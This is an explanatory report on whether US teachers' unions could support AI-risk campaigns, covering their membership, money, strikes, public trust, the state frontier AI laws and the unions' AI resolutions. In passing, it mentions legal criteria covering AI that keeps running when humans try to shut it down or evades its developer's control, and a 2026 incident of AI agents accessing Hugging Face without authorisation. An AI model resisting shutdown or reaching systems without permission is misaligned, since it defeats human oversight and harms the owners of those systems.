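# Teachers' unions and professional associations in campaigns on AI policy: precedents and strategy

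## Teachers' unions, professional associations and AI-risk campaigns

Teachers' unions represent school or college staff in bargaining with employers over pay and conditions, and also take part in politics. The two largest in the United States are the National Education Association (NEA) and the American Federation of Teachers (AFT). In the past few years, AI-risk campaigners have begun to seek the support of teachers' unions. These campaign groups aim primarily to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over AI systems. They want governments to impose legal duties on the companies that build the most capable models, but have few members of their own to press for such laws.

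The NEA has 2.8 million members, including retired teachers, student teachers and classroom assistants, according to *Nation's Largest Teachers' Union Will Elect New Leader at Annual Confab* (Sparks, 2026). The AFT counted 1.875 million, including nurses, government employees and university staff (AFT, 2026). Adding the two totals counts some people twice, because merged organisations in several states belong to both unions.

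### Unions and associations

A professional association is also a membership body for an occupation, but it works through expertise, standards and lobbying, and usually does not bargain with employers. The American Medical Association is the best-known American example. In teaching, the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics publishes standards for what pupils should learn and has no contract with any school district.

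Much of the difference between unions and professional associations is legal. Where state law allows collective bargaining and most of a district's teachers choose a union, the district has to negotiate with that union, and the resulting contract binds both sides. A professional association has no such legal power over an employer. Its influence depends on its reputation for expertise and, in some occupations, on a say in who may practise.

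The NEA began in 1857 as a professional association and later became a union as well. For a century its members included superintendents and principals as well as classroom teachers, and the administrators largely ran it. It gathered research, lobbied for school funding and considered strikes unprofessional. The AFT, founded in 1916, was a labour union from the start. In 1961 New York City's teachers chose the AFT's local over an NEA-backed rival to bargain for them, and the NEA faced a competitor that could win contracts. Over the following decade or so the NEA took up bargaining itself, and the administrators gradually left.

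The NEA is still partly the professional association it was before it became a union. Sparks lists its long-term positions, which range from early childhood education and teacher autonomy to performance pay and collective bargaining, and the same assembly of delegates votes on all of them. In North Carolina, where state law forbids public employers to sign union contracts, the NEA's branch still works much as the whole NEA did before the 1960s. A body's name is therefore a poor guide to whether it is a union or an association, because those terms describe what it can do in a given place.

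A teacher normally joins a local, which deals with one school district. The local belongs to a state affiliate, which lobbies the legislature and helps locals with bargaining. State affiliates differ greatly in size. According to Sparks, the NEA's Connecticut affiliate has 40,000 members and its New Jersey affiliate has 200,000. The national union lobbies Congress and sets national policy by resolution, a formal text that becomes the organisation's position once delegates or an executive body vote for it. State affiliates and locals, which are also called affiliates, can hold positions of their own.

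Two further levels are federations of unions. The AFL-CIO, the main American one, co-ordinates lobbying and election work across industries. The AFT belongs to it, as do some NEA locals, but the national NEA does not. Education International, based in Brussels, includes teachers' organisations from most of the world's countries, among them the NEA and the AFT, and represents them before bodies such as UNESCO. Neither federation bargains with school districts or can order a member union to take up a cause. A campaigner who wants a state law therefore has most to gain from the state affiliate, which is not bound by either federation's statements.

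### What the campaigners ask for

The campaigners' demands range from safety testing, the mildest, to bans. They say a developer should check a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, before releasing it. They also want outside audits, because a company has reasons to judge its own work leniently. Incident reporting rules would require a developer to tell a public authority when something goes badly wrong. Liability rules would let people harmed by an AI system recover damages from the company behind it.

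Other demands concern the speed of AI development. PauseAI, an activist group, wants to halt the development of AI that matches people in every area. A conditional demand, cited in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, is that chief executives commit to a pause if everyone else does too. The most far-reaching demand is a ban on superintelligence.

By the end of 2026, people were using the word "superintelligence" in three senses. Campaigners generally mean an AI system that far outperforms people at almost every kind of intellectual work, the sense that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made familiar in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A statute needs criteria that a court can check, so the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, lists abilities. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities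 And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), these include speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without authorisation and continuing to run when a human tries to shut the system down. Some of these abilities, taken singly, are much easier to attain than superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. In July 2026, for example, a large number of AI agents accessed Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without authorisation, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

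The White House uses the term in yet another sense. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", signed the same day, is therefore about AI in general. A union delegate who knows only its title could easily think the campaigners have got what they wanted.

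Most items on the list are similar to proposals in Congress. The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Two other bills would make developers or operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. The Sanders–Casar bill would also pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. None of these bills was law at the start of December 2026.

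### Frontier rules in late 2026

Frontier rules impose legal duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. In the United States, only states have enacted comprehensive ones. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and the first parts of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard.

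Each state targets "catastrophic risk". The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in one incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition applies only if the model also gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

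Large developers must publish a plan for managing such risks and report on new models by the time they are released. They must also report critical incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the California and New York deadlines. Only Illinois requires yearly outside audits, which will not begin before 2028. The maximum fine for a first violation in New York or Illinois is $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for a large developer.

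The three laws meet only some of the campaigners' demands, and those are the milder ones. Developers have to disclose and report, but the Illinois act gives injured people no new right to sue, and none of the laws slows AI development or bars superintelligence.

New York opened its registration portal for large AI developers on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit, which is mentioned in National Law Review's guide for companies, *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

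At federal level, six companies have voluntarily signed the White House accord. It commits them to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a review by a board committee, but Baker Botts notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. On 3 December the government and the companies set a deadline of the end of 2026 for having an auditor in place, and they aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Democrats won both houses of the next Congress in the November elections, but Lau, Frame and colleagues still expected that states might move faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

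### Why campaigners want large memberships

AI-risk advocacy began among researchers at the AI companies, officials and think-tank staff. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this insider approach with results including President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and parts of the European Union's AI Act. The Trump administration then rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its act. Few voters had asked for either measure, which may help explain why governments could retreat from them with so little backlash.

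AI-risk campaigners draw small crowds. A protest in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer, while the NEA's yearly assembly brings together nearly 7,000. Leading the Future, a pro-industry network of political funds, had by then reported raising more than $75 million. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, argues that the cause will never match the industry's money and influence "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together". Teachers' unions attract attention for this reason. They have full-time lobbyists and members in practically every legislative district, and AI is already on their agenda. The AFT passed a resolution on it at its 2026 convention.

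Some people who share the campaigners' fears disagree. The commentator Anton Leicht expects a broad movement to take up everyone else's grievances and drop the one about extinction. This is dilution, the loss or weakening of one partner's demand during negotiation of a joint text such as the Pro-Human AI Declaration. A 2025 poll by Seismic found that existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Transformer treats this as a reason to join a coalition, since the issue cannot get onto the agenda alone. The finding is an equally good reason to expect coalition partners to give the issue up first.

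PauseAI US welcomes people with any worry about AI if they agree with its proposed solutions. That can work for individuals who join a campaign group. But a union has its own delegates and procedures, so it is unlikely to endorse proposals it did not help write.

Allying with teachers' unions also carries a partisan risk. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that the cause absolutely must avoid the polarisation that overtook climate change. The Democratic leader in the House and several other Democrats spoke at the AFT's convention, and Republican-led states have spent years passing laws to restrict teachers' unions. An alliance with the unions therefore helps a campaign reach lawmakers in some capitols but may well reduce its access in others.

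### Three different aims

"AI policy" can mean three things to a teachers' union, and people on both sides of a possible alliance confuse them.

Rules for AI in schools govern which tools a school may let pupils use directly, at what age, and what happens to the pupils' data. School boards, education departments and legislatures write them. Rules for AI at work govern whether software may rate teachers' performance or replace some of them, and whether a teacher makes the final decision on a grade. A union can win these rules in a contract, which binds the district that signed it. Frontier rules bind the developer, wherever its product is used. A union cannot win them by bargaining with a school district, because no district decides how OpenAI trains a model.

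Most of the demands that teachers' unions and professional associations make for their members and the people they serve are for rules in schools or at work, while AI-risk campaigners' demands are almost all for rules on frontier AI.

If a union's New York affiliate persuaded the legislature to keep chatbots out of elementary classrooms, districts would cancel their subscriptions, and the union could fairly claim a victory for pupils. But the developer would go on training its next model as before. Its duties under the RAISE Act would not change, because they depend on computing power, revenue and a connection to New York, regardless of whether children use the product. A frontier law, in turn, does little to govern which tutoring program a school chooses, because buying an ordinary AI application does not by itself bring a business under the RAISE Act's developer duties, as National Law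 Review points out.

New York's statutes are divided the same way. In October 2026 the governor signed a law that, from June 2027, restricts manipulative and flattering chatbot responses to minors. It protects children both in and out of school, and is separate from the RAISE Act.

As introduced in Congress in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act could have divided teachers' unions from AI-risk campaigners. It contained a pre-emption clause, a provision by which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, that would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the bill would have spared state protections for minors and state rules for organisations that merely use AI. A teachers' union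 that judged the bill by its effect on pupils could therefore have found little to oppose in the clause, even though the clause would have prevented a fourth state from copying Illinois's audits, as some campaigners might have hoped to see.

On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, released an outline that changed the clause so that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. The full text had not been released when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) appeared ten days later. Lau and colleagues noted that Trahan's Republican co-author had not agreed to the change.

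Even opponents of broad pre-emption divide the subject this way. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told a panel on 1 December that states should keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Under that arrangement, a state affiliate could achieve a lot for pupils through its own legislature, but the campaigners would need Congress to act on their demands.

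## Judging what an organisation can contribute

A teachers' union can give a campaign money, lobbyists, expertise, public trust, members and their votes, a presence in every district and the ability to strike. Unions built them up to win better pay and better-funded schools. Only some of these resources would also help much in passing rules on frontier AI.

### Members and their votes

A union's national membership claim is easy to check. Unions with annual receipts of $250,000 or more report their membership to the US Department of Labor, and an officer who knowingly signs a false report can face prosecution. The American Federation of Teachers' *Form LM-2 Labor Organization Annual Report* (2025) lists 1,828,112 members at the end of June 2025. In July 2026 the AFT announced 1.875 million, about 47,000 more. The increase is plausible, because the union had gained nearly 60,000 members through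 new bargaining groups in the previous year, according to *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities* (Sparks, 2026). Most of those groups were in healthcare, though, so the growth added little to the AFT's strength in schools. The NEA reported 2,846,104 members for the year to August 2025, according to The Center Square's *Taxpayer-backed teacher unions receive $390M in dues*.

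Affiliates' membership claims need more care. The Illinois Policy Institute's *15,600 IFT members don't exist, according to a union filing* reports that the Illinois Federation of Teachers publicly claimed 15,600 more members than the 89,372 in its federal filing. The institute is a critic of the union, but anyone can look up the filing. Unions made up only of state and local government employees do not have to file, so many locals' claims cannot be checked this way.

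Members are useful to a campaign only if they act, and the best evidence that teachers do so comes from school board elections. In *Political Control and the Power of the Agent* (2006), Terry Moe compared turnout among teachers and other registered voters in California. Teachers who lived in the district where they worked were two to seven times as likely to vote as other residents. Turnout was much lower among teachers who worked in a different district and so had much less reason to care who won. This difference suggests that teachers voted because they were choosing their employer, and not simply because they were more dutiful citizens than their neighbours.

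Sarah Anzia studied how teachers' turnout in school district elections affects their pay. Many districts hold these elections on days when nothing else is on the ballot, and few people vote. In *Election Timing and the Electoral Influence of Interest Groups* (2011), she found that these districts paid experienced teachers over 3 per cent more than districts that voted on the same day as national or state elections. Districts that choose separate election dates may differ in other ways, so her later study of Texas is stronger evidence. A 2006 law forced about a fifth of the state's school districts to move to the national election date, and those districts then gave teachers smaller raises than the others did.

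Both findings concern pay and come from small elections in which teachers have an obvious stake. A union campaigning on rules for frontier AI has neither advantage. Turnout in congressional and state legislative races is far higher, so the union's members make up a smaller share of voters, and few teachers will choose a candidate for her views on outside audits of AI developers.

Unions can still influence who runs and who wins. Sparks reported that the AFT wanted members to knock on doors for education-focused candidates in the 2026 midterms and to run for office themselves. But a candidate the union picks for her record on school funding may have no view on rules for frontier AI, or may oppose them. A campaigner should ask whether the union's candidate questionnaire mentions AI developers, and whether a candidate could lose the endorsement over a bad answer.

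Unions don't need to make voters uneasy about AI, because most already are. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an NBC exit poll cited in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). But that unease can be directed at many different issues. Winning Democrats in Texas and Ohio campaigned on data centres, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Unions have also directed it towards jobs. At the AFL-CIO's convention in June 2026, leaders of its 65 unions called for significant AI regulation, but Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) describes their complaint as a lack of plans to protect workers. A union could help by telling its members which bill on frontier AI to support, since most of them will never have heard of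 one.

### Presence in every district

About 70 per cent of American teachers take part in unions, according to Deseret News (2026). To see what that might mean for a vote in Congress, suppose 1 per cent of the AFT's members call their representative about a bill on frontier AI. The 1 per cent figure is chosen to make the arithmetic easy and does not come from any past campaign.

One per cent of 1.875 million members is 18,750 people, or about 43 callers in each of the 435 congressional districts if they are spread evenly. At 0.1 per cent, each district would have about four callers, and at 5 per cent, about 216. The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed response rate, the figure a campaigner is least likely to know. The best guide would be the union's own figures for how many members responded to its last few appeals, especially any unrelated to schools.

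Forty-three calls in a week about an obscure bill might well get a congressional office's attention, even though the same number of votes would almost never decide a House election. One exception was in Iowa in 2020, when a candidate won by six votes. But AFT members are concentrated in places such as New York, so some representatives would hear from hundreds of people and others from nobody.

State legislatures have smaller districts, but the size of the affiliate matters even more there. One per cent of the NEA's 200,000 members in New Jersey is 2,000 people, or 50 for each of the state's 40 legislative districts. The same share of its 40,000 members in Connecticut is 400, or fewer than three for each of the 151 seats in the lower house. A campaigner who wants a bill to get out of committee should ask the affiliate how many of its members live in the districts of the legislators on that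 committee.

Unions can also get people to turn up. The NEA counted more than 4,000 events in all 50 states on May Day 2026, a figure quoted disapprovingly in the Senate HELP Committee's *Corrupting Our Classrooms* (2026). This is the organisers' own count and includes other groups' work, but no AI-risk group could organise nearly as many events. The events were part of a general labour protest, however, and a union might get a much smaller response if it called for AI companies to report incidents.

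Teachers' unions may add least to a campaign where they are largest. California, New York and Illinois all have large teachers' unions and already have frontier AI laws. Unions there could help to defend or strengthen those laws. A campaign would gain more from a powerful local ally in a Republican-led state without a frontier law, but the teachers' union there is usually weaker.

### Money and lobbyists

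The AFT reported in its filing that it spent $41.5 million on political activities and lobbying in the year to June 2025, about 15 per cent of everything it paid out. The NEA spent $51.7 million in its most recent fiscal year, according to Zeale, which took the number from a critical report by the Network Contagion Research Institute and others. The total is about $93 million, although the two fiscal years do not quite match.

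Block (2026) wrote in The Free Press that the same report found the NEA spent less than $46 million of its $450 million budget on representing members. The critics see this as neglect, but the national figure is a poor measure of how well the NEA serves its members, because most bargaining takes place in locals and state affiliates, which have their own budgets.

Only part of the $93 million could go to frontier rules, because it also has to cover everything from school vouchers to healthcare. Two political groups that work only on AI together spent more than $93 million on the 2026 midterms. NDTV Profit reports over $63 million for Public First, which favours stricter rules and has money from Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future, which opposes them. If both teachers' unions gave 1 per cent of a year's political spending to frontier rules, again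 purely as an assumption, they would add less than $1 million. Public First spent fifteen times as much supporting the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act in a single Manhattan primary, which he lost.

The unions' donations add to the partisan risk of an alliance. At least 94 per cent of what teachers' unions have given to candidates and parties since 1990 has gone to Democrats, according to the OpenSecrets figures that Deseret News cites.

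Lobbyists are probably more useful to the campaigners than donations, because they know the committee staff and can often tell which legislators are undecided. The NEA reported $2.6 million of federal lobbying across recent filings up to January 2026, according to Congress.wiki's *National Education Association*. The $51.7 million figure is much higher because the Labor Department's category also covers election work and other political activity.

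Federal lobbying reports list the subjects an organisation lobbied on and often the bills, so a campaigner can search them for the FRONTIER Act by name. They also show how many other issues its lobbyists have to cover. According to Legis1, the NEA's report for the first quarter of 2026 covers ten issue areas and lists a Republican bill to repeal the union's federal charter. A lobbyist who has to defend the charter will have little time for AI audits. Adding the union's logo to a joint letter takes almost no effort, so a promise of meetings with named legislators is a better sign of commitment.

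### Strikes

A teachers' strike puts pressure on a school district, which has no say over AI developers. The Hollywood screenwriters' strike of 2023, by contrast, shut down the studios that were deciding how to use AI in scripts. Most American states also forbid teachers to strike, and the AFT's national office paid no strike benefits in the year to June 2025.

Teachers' strikes can nevertheless change what politicians talk about. In *Elevating Education in Politics*, Melissa Arnold Lyon and Matthew Kraft found that American teacher strikes roughly doubled the likelihood that a television advertisement in a congressional campaign mentioned education. They matched a record of strikes with the advertisements, then compared the change in advertising where teachers had struck with the change over the same period where they had not. This method, difference-in-differences, removes fixed differences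 between places and trends they all share.

That is a notable effect on people who had no power to settle the strikes. But parents can easily see the connection between a closed school and education policy. If teachers closed schools to demand a pause in AI training, candidates might just as easily talk about the lost lessons as about AI. Advertisements also don't necessarily lead to legislation, and the study did not test whether Congress did anything more for schools.

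Lyon and Kraft's later work with Matthew Steinberg, *The Causes and Consequences of U.S. Teacher Strikes* (2024), covers 772 strikes between 2007 and 2023. On average, the strikes raised teachers' compensation by 8 per cent. New state money paid for much of the increase, so local strikes did affect state budgets. But the strikers were asking for more of the school funding their legislature already provided every year, which is different from asking for a new duty on a company in San Francisco.

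### Expertise and public trust

Teachers can describe how pupils use chatbots, which matters for rules on student-facing AI, but they have no special knowledge of whether a model can help to make a pathogen or escape its developer's control. Where rules on frontier AI overlap with labour law, union staff may know more than the campaigners. For instance, unions have long experience of protecting employees who report hazards, and an incident-reporting law works better if a developer's staff can speak without losing their jobs. Campaigners can test a union's expertise by giving its lawyers a draft bill and seeing whether their comments improve it.

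Teachers are more popular than their unions. Goldberg, Owens and Woodworth surveyed 1,447 adults in September 2025 for *Who Do Americans Trust to Make Educational Decisions on Behalf of Children?* (2026). Gallup's *Work and Education* (2026) shows that approval of unions in general is higher than trust in teachers' unions, but the questions were different.

| Question | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
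|---|---|---|---|
| Trust public school teachers to make educational decisions for children | 75% | 88% | 61% |
| Trust teachers' unions to do so | 56% | 73% | 36% |
| Approve of labour unions | 71% | 89% | 52% |

A teacher who speaks for herself is therefore likely to get a better hearing from Republicans than a union official would, but she will not be seen as neutral either. In December 2025, Democrats were 40 percentage points more likely than Republicans to rate high school teachers' honesty and ethics highly, according to Gallup's *Nurses Continue to Lead in Honesty and Ethics Ratings*.

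Half of all adults gave high school teachers a good rating in that poll, as Michael Foust reported for Crosswalk. This was a record low. In a Gallup poll a year earlier, 61 per cent gave grade-school teachers a good rating, second only to nurses, according to *Public Trust in Elementary School Teachers Declines* (Blad, 2025). The two polls asked about different teachers, so the gap between them is not a one-year fall. Union leaders had their best rating ever in December 2025, at only 27 per cent.

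National averages also hide local differences in opinion. Only 27.5 per cent of Chicago voters viewed the Chicago Teachers Union favourably in a February 2026 survey that Smith (2026) reported in *Poll*. The Illinois Policy Institute, which employs Smith and campaigns against the union, commissioned the survey, which is a reason to treat the result with some caution. A campaign considering putting the union's name on a leaflet in Chicago would still want to run its own poll first.

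None of these questions was about AI. The AFL-CIO did ask about it, and found that people trusted unions more than employers or either political party to protect workers from its harms. The federation has an interest in that answer, which concerns only the workplace. It is still unclear whether people would believe a teachers' union about cyberattacks or loss of human control. A campaign could test this fairly cheaply by showing randomly chosen voters the same argument for outside audits, attributed to a teacher for some and to a union or an AI researcher for others.

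### School reopening in 2020–21

During the pandemic, teachers' unions had an unusual chance to influence decisions about a danger that reached well beyond schools. In the autumn of 2020 each American school district had to decide whether to teach in person, online or both, and many unions argued against an early return to classrooms.

In *Are School Reopening Decisions Related to Union Influence?* (2021), Corey DeAngelis and Christos Makridis compared 835 districts. Those in places with stronger unions were less likely to reopen in person, even after the authors adjusted for local demographics. In *Politics, Markets, and Pandemics* (2022), Michael Hartney and Leslie Finger studied about 10,000 districts and found that local partisanship and union strength explained districts' choices better than the severity of the local outbreak did.

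Neither study could randomly assign strong unions to districts. Places with strong unions also tend to have more Democratic voters, and Democrats were more worried about the virus, so school boards may have been responding partly to parents' views. Statistical controls reduce this problem but don't remove it. The results are good evidence that unions had an effect, but weaker evidence of its size.

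The AFT also had some influence in Washington. In February 2021 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, issued guidance on reopening schools. Emails released under a freedom of information request showed that the AFT had commented on a draft and at least two of its suggestions appeared in the final text. One was about alternative work for staff at high risk from Covid-19, and the other was a statement that the guidance might need updating if a new variant spread widely.

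All sides agree that the contact took place. Republican members of Congress argued that the CDC had let a political ally edit scientific advice, and that sharing a draft like this was unusual. The CDC and the AFT replied that agencies routinely consult the people who have to carry out their guidance, and the union said it had wanted schools to reopen safely. Its president, Randi Weingarten, was still answering questions about the contact before a House subcommittee in April 2023.

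The case is less encouraging for frontier rules than it first looks. The unions were resisting a change in their own members' workplaces, and districts needed those members to open schools. Passing a frontier law requires a legislature to act, and AI companies can operate without teachers' co-operation. The CDC also had an obvious reason to ask the AFT about classrooms, but a regulator writing rules for model audits would have no obvious reason to consult a teachers' union. As the emails show, a union's private comments to an agency may also become public and damage both of them.

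### Workers who build AI

Unlike teachers, employees of an AI company can interrupt the work that frontier AI rules cover. They are too few for their votes to matter much, but their skills are hard to replace at short notice. Some AI-risk campaigners have therefore wondered whether to organise them.

*Unions for AI safety?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a union of data scientists and engineers across several AI companies. Its members could demand slower development and, if the companies refused, slow or stop work at every company at once. That would partly solve the problem of a cautious company falling behind its competitors. The post adds that unions often protect employees who report safety violations. *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, from the same forum, argues that regulation is often toothless and that a unionised workforce would have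 real leverage over a company's direction.

Replies to both posts raise the possibility that staff are less cautious than their managers. One commenter had talked to employees at major AI companies and thought they generally worried less about safety than the leadership did. Another recalled reports of people leaving Google for companies such as OpenAI because Google was too slow. Many employees also own shares that gain value if the company moves fast. If staff are less cautious, a union might lobby against the rules that campaigners want.

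The proposal's supporters answer that managers are rewarded for taking risks that everyone else bears too, while employees who own no stock gain less from speed and could lose their own jobs to automation. The first post also argues that what matters is how a company behaves when its managers have to bargain with a union, even if the union's members are no more cautious than the managers. This argument is reasonable if bargaining mostly causes delay, but much less persuasive if the union bargains for higher pay and a bigger share of the profits from the next model.

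American labour law is another obstacle. Private employers have to bargain over wages, hours and other conditions of employment, but that duty probably doesn't cover a decision to train a larger model. The legal right to unionise does not cover supervisors, which may exclude some senior researchers. Employers can permanently replace workers who strike for economic reasons, and for an engineer on a work visa, losing the job can mean leaving the country. At Google DeepMind in London, where different laws apply, staff have tried to organise over military contracts. Their effort shows that AI researchers will sometimes act together on an ethical question, though not necessarily the one the campaigners are raising.

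One reply to the second post suggests an association of machine-learning workers from many companies, modelled on the scientists' groups that formed after the atomic bomb. It would not need a majority at any one workplace and could work across borders. But its members would lack the legal protection of a recognised union, and no company would have to negotiate with them. Employees could also promise in advance to resign if their company crossed a stated line, but resigning would use up their bargaining power all at once, and anyone with unvested shares would lose a lot of money.

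AI-company employees issued a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026. A letter is much easier to organise than a union because it requires no recognition vote or strike. It can influence legislators, who may take a warning more seriously from people who build the systems than from a teachers' union with a thousand times as many members. But a letter alone does not oblige an employer to do anything. Campaigners can better judge its strength by finding out what the signatories are prepared to do if their employers ignore it.

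A comment under *Unions for AI safety?* suggests that members of education unions could also gain some leverage over developers by refusing to spend money on AI products until the companies adopt certain safety measures. Teachers could do this without knowing how to build a model or persuading a legislature. But school districts sign the large contracts, and a teacher who cancels a personal subscription costs a developer very little. To have much effect, the boycott would have to include the districts, which would have to give up tools they had chosen for their schools to change how a company trains its models.

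## Finding out where teachers' unions already stand on AI

Before asking a teachers' union for support, a campaigner can look up what it has already agreed to. The larger unions now have several texts on AI, some more binding than others. A president can give a speech or sign a letter on her own initiative, while a resolution remains union policy until the union replaces it.

Resolutions in American unions usually have a preamble of "whereas" clauses, which give the reasons, and operative "resolved" clauses, which commit the union to do or demand something. A striking sentence gets into a preamble fairly easily because nobody has to act on it. For AI-risk campaigners, the best example is the American Federation of Teachers' first resolution on AI.

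### The AFT from 2023 to 2026

On 30 May 2023 the heads of leading AI companies and hundreds of researchers published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Two days later the AFT adopted a resolution, *Social Media, Artificial Intelligence and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which quotes the statement in the third of its 17 preamble clauses. In the eight operative clauses, the union asks for strict rules on privacy, security and well-being, fair access to the technology, and research on AI in schools and healthcare. None of these clauses mentions extinction or loss of control.

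Campaigners for liability rules could still fairly quote one operative clause, which calls for AI developers to answer for "real-world harm and impacts". The clause is weaker support for safety testing before release or for a pause, since a developer answers for harm only after it has happened.

AFT's 2024 resolution, *Artificial Intelligence*, leaves out the extinction statement and is more hopeful about the technology. The union wanted equal access to AI, training for its members and a say when companies develop products and governments write rules. It also asserted that AI's impact at work is a mandatory subject of bargaining, meaning that employers must negotiate over it. Labour boards and courts decide whether that is so, but the resolution encourages affiliates to press the claim. The AFT's executive council is supposed to review the text periodically, so the union expected its position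 to change.

The AFT's position on AI changed within two years. In 2025 the union was setting up a training academy with AI companies, but by May 2026 it wanted to keep pupils away from much of the technology. Sparks (2026) drew this contrast at the time in *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*. Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, had just presented a ten-point plan called "Devices down, eyes up, hands-on", which she sets out in her own words in AFT's *Where We Stand*. She proposed no screens up to second grade without a compelling reason, no student-facing AI (tools that pupils use directly) in elementary schools, and no companion chatbots for anyone under 16. The plan also covered privacy standards for school suppliers, independent research and a "tech tax" on large companies. Several points, such as better school funding, would have been in an AFT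 plan even without AI.

Weingarten said she was not calling for an AI ban. A longer excerpt of the speech, Education International's *Devices down, eyes up, hands-on* (2026), includes her view that AI "is here to stay". That view matters to a campaigner who hopes to halt AI development. Her reasons also came from the debate over children's use of phones and social media. In a June column for the AFT, she traced her change of mind to a conversation with Jonathan Haidt, whose book *The Anxious Generation* is about the harm these do to children.

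On 18 July 2026 the AFT's convention adopted *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which turned much of the plan into formal policy and added a good deal. It has 29 operative clauses: eight on children, seven on economic inequality and taxation, five on democracy and wider social harm, five on work, three on the environment and a general one at the start. Neither these clauses nor the preamble mentions extinction or loss of control.

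The clause closest to the campaigners' aims calls for democratic oversight, regulation and human accountability in the "development and use" of AI. The word "development" matters because most other clauses concern how employers, schools or governments use the technology. The same clause opposes the unrestricted use of AI in warfare and surveillance.

Some of the environmental demands could affect AI developers more directly. The AFT wants enforceable limits on how much energy and water data centres and other large computing operations use. Strict enough limits could slow the training of the largest models, which no American frontier AI law does. But the union asked for them because of climate change and the strain on local communities, and it would have no obvious reason to keep supporting them if data centres ran on clean power.

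Campaigners who search the resolution for their own vocabulary can misread it. "AI safety" appears in a clause about standards for companies that sell to schools, next to pupils' data privacy and cybersecurity. "Untested" appears in a clause against bringing unsafe or untested AI systems into workplaces without consultation, which also defends workers who refuse them. A union that already objects to untested tools in a hospital or classroom may be open to an argument for testing models before release, but it has not yet accepted that argument.

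The table separates the reasons in each text from the demands. Weingarten's plan has no preamble, so its row covers only the ten points.

| AFT text | Extinction or loss of control | Workplace rights | Pupils | Duties on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 resolution | Preamble: quotes the extinction statement. Operative: none | Preamble: condemns use of AI against bargaining rights. Operative: general call for worker protections | Preamble: harm to young users. Operative: research and school guidelines | Preamble: developers put profit first. Operative: accountability for real-world harm |
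| 2024 resolution | None in either part | Preamble: opposes displacement. Operative: AI as a mandatory subject of bargaining | Preamble: benefits and privacy risks. Operative: equal access and pupils' well-being | Preamble: failure to hold companies accountable. Operative: ethical standards for development |
| May 2026 plan | None | Intellectual property and teachers' classroom decisions | No student-facing AI in elementary schools; no companion chatbots under 16 | Standards for school suppliers; tech tax |
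| July 2026 resolution | None in either part | Preamble: displacement and surveillance. Operative: bargaining rights and a right to refuse | Preamble: harm to development. Operative: the May limits | Preamble: corporations avoid accountability. Operative: oversight of development, environmental limits, tech tax |

The AFT may have dropped the extinction statement because its leaders no longer wanted to be associated with it. It is at least as likely that the drafters were responding to that week's news in 2023 and to concerns about screens in 2026. It is impossible to tell which from the texts alone. The AFT has also signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a joint text with other groups, so the resolutions are not its whole record. The July resolution does not repeal the 2023 one, so a campaigner could still quote the clause on developers, but should first ask the union's staff whether they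 consider it current.

### The National Education Association

The NEA's delegates approved a policy statement on AI in July 2024. The draft its board sent them, *Proposed Policy Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2024), has five principles. They put pupils and educators at the centre, require evidence that a tool works, protect data, seek equal access and support AI literacy, meaning an understanding of how AI works and when to distrust it. Under the draft, AI analysis alone should never decide high-stakes questions such as a teacher's evaluation or a pupil's graduation.

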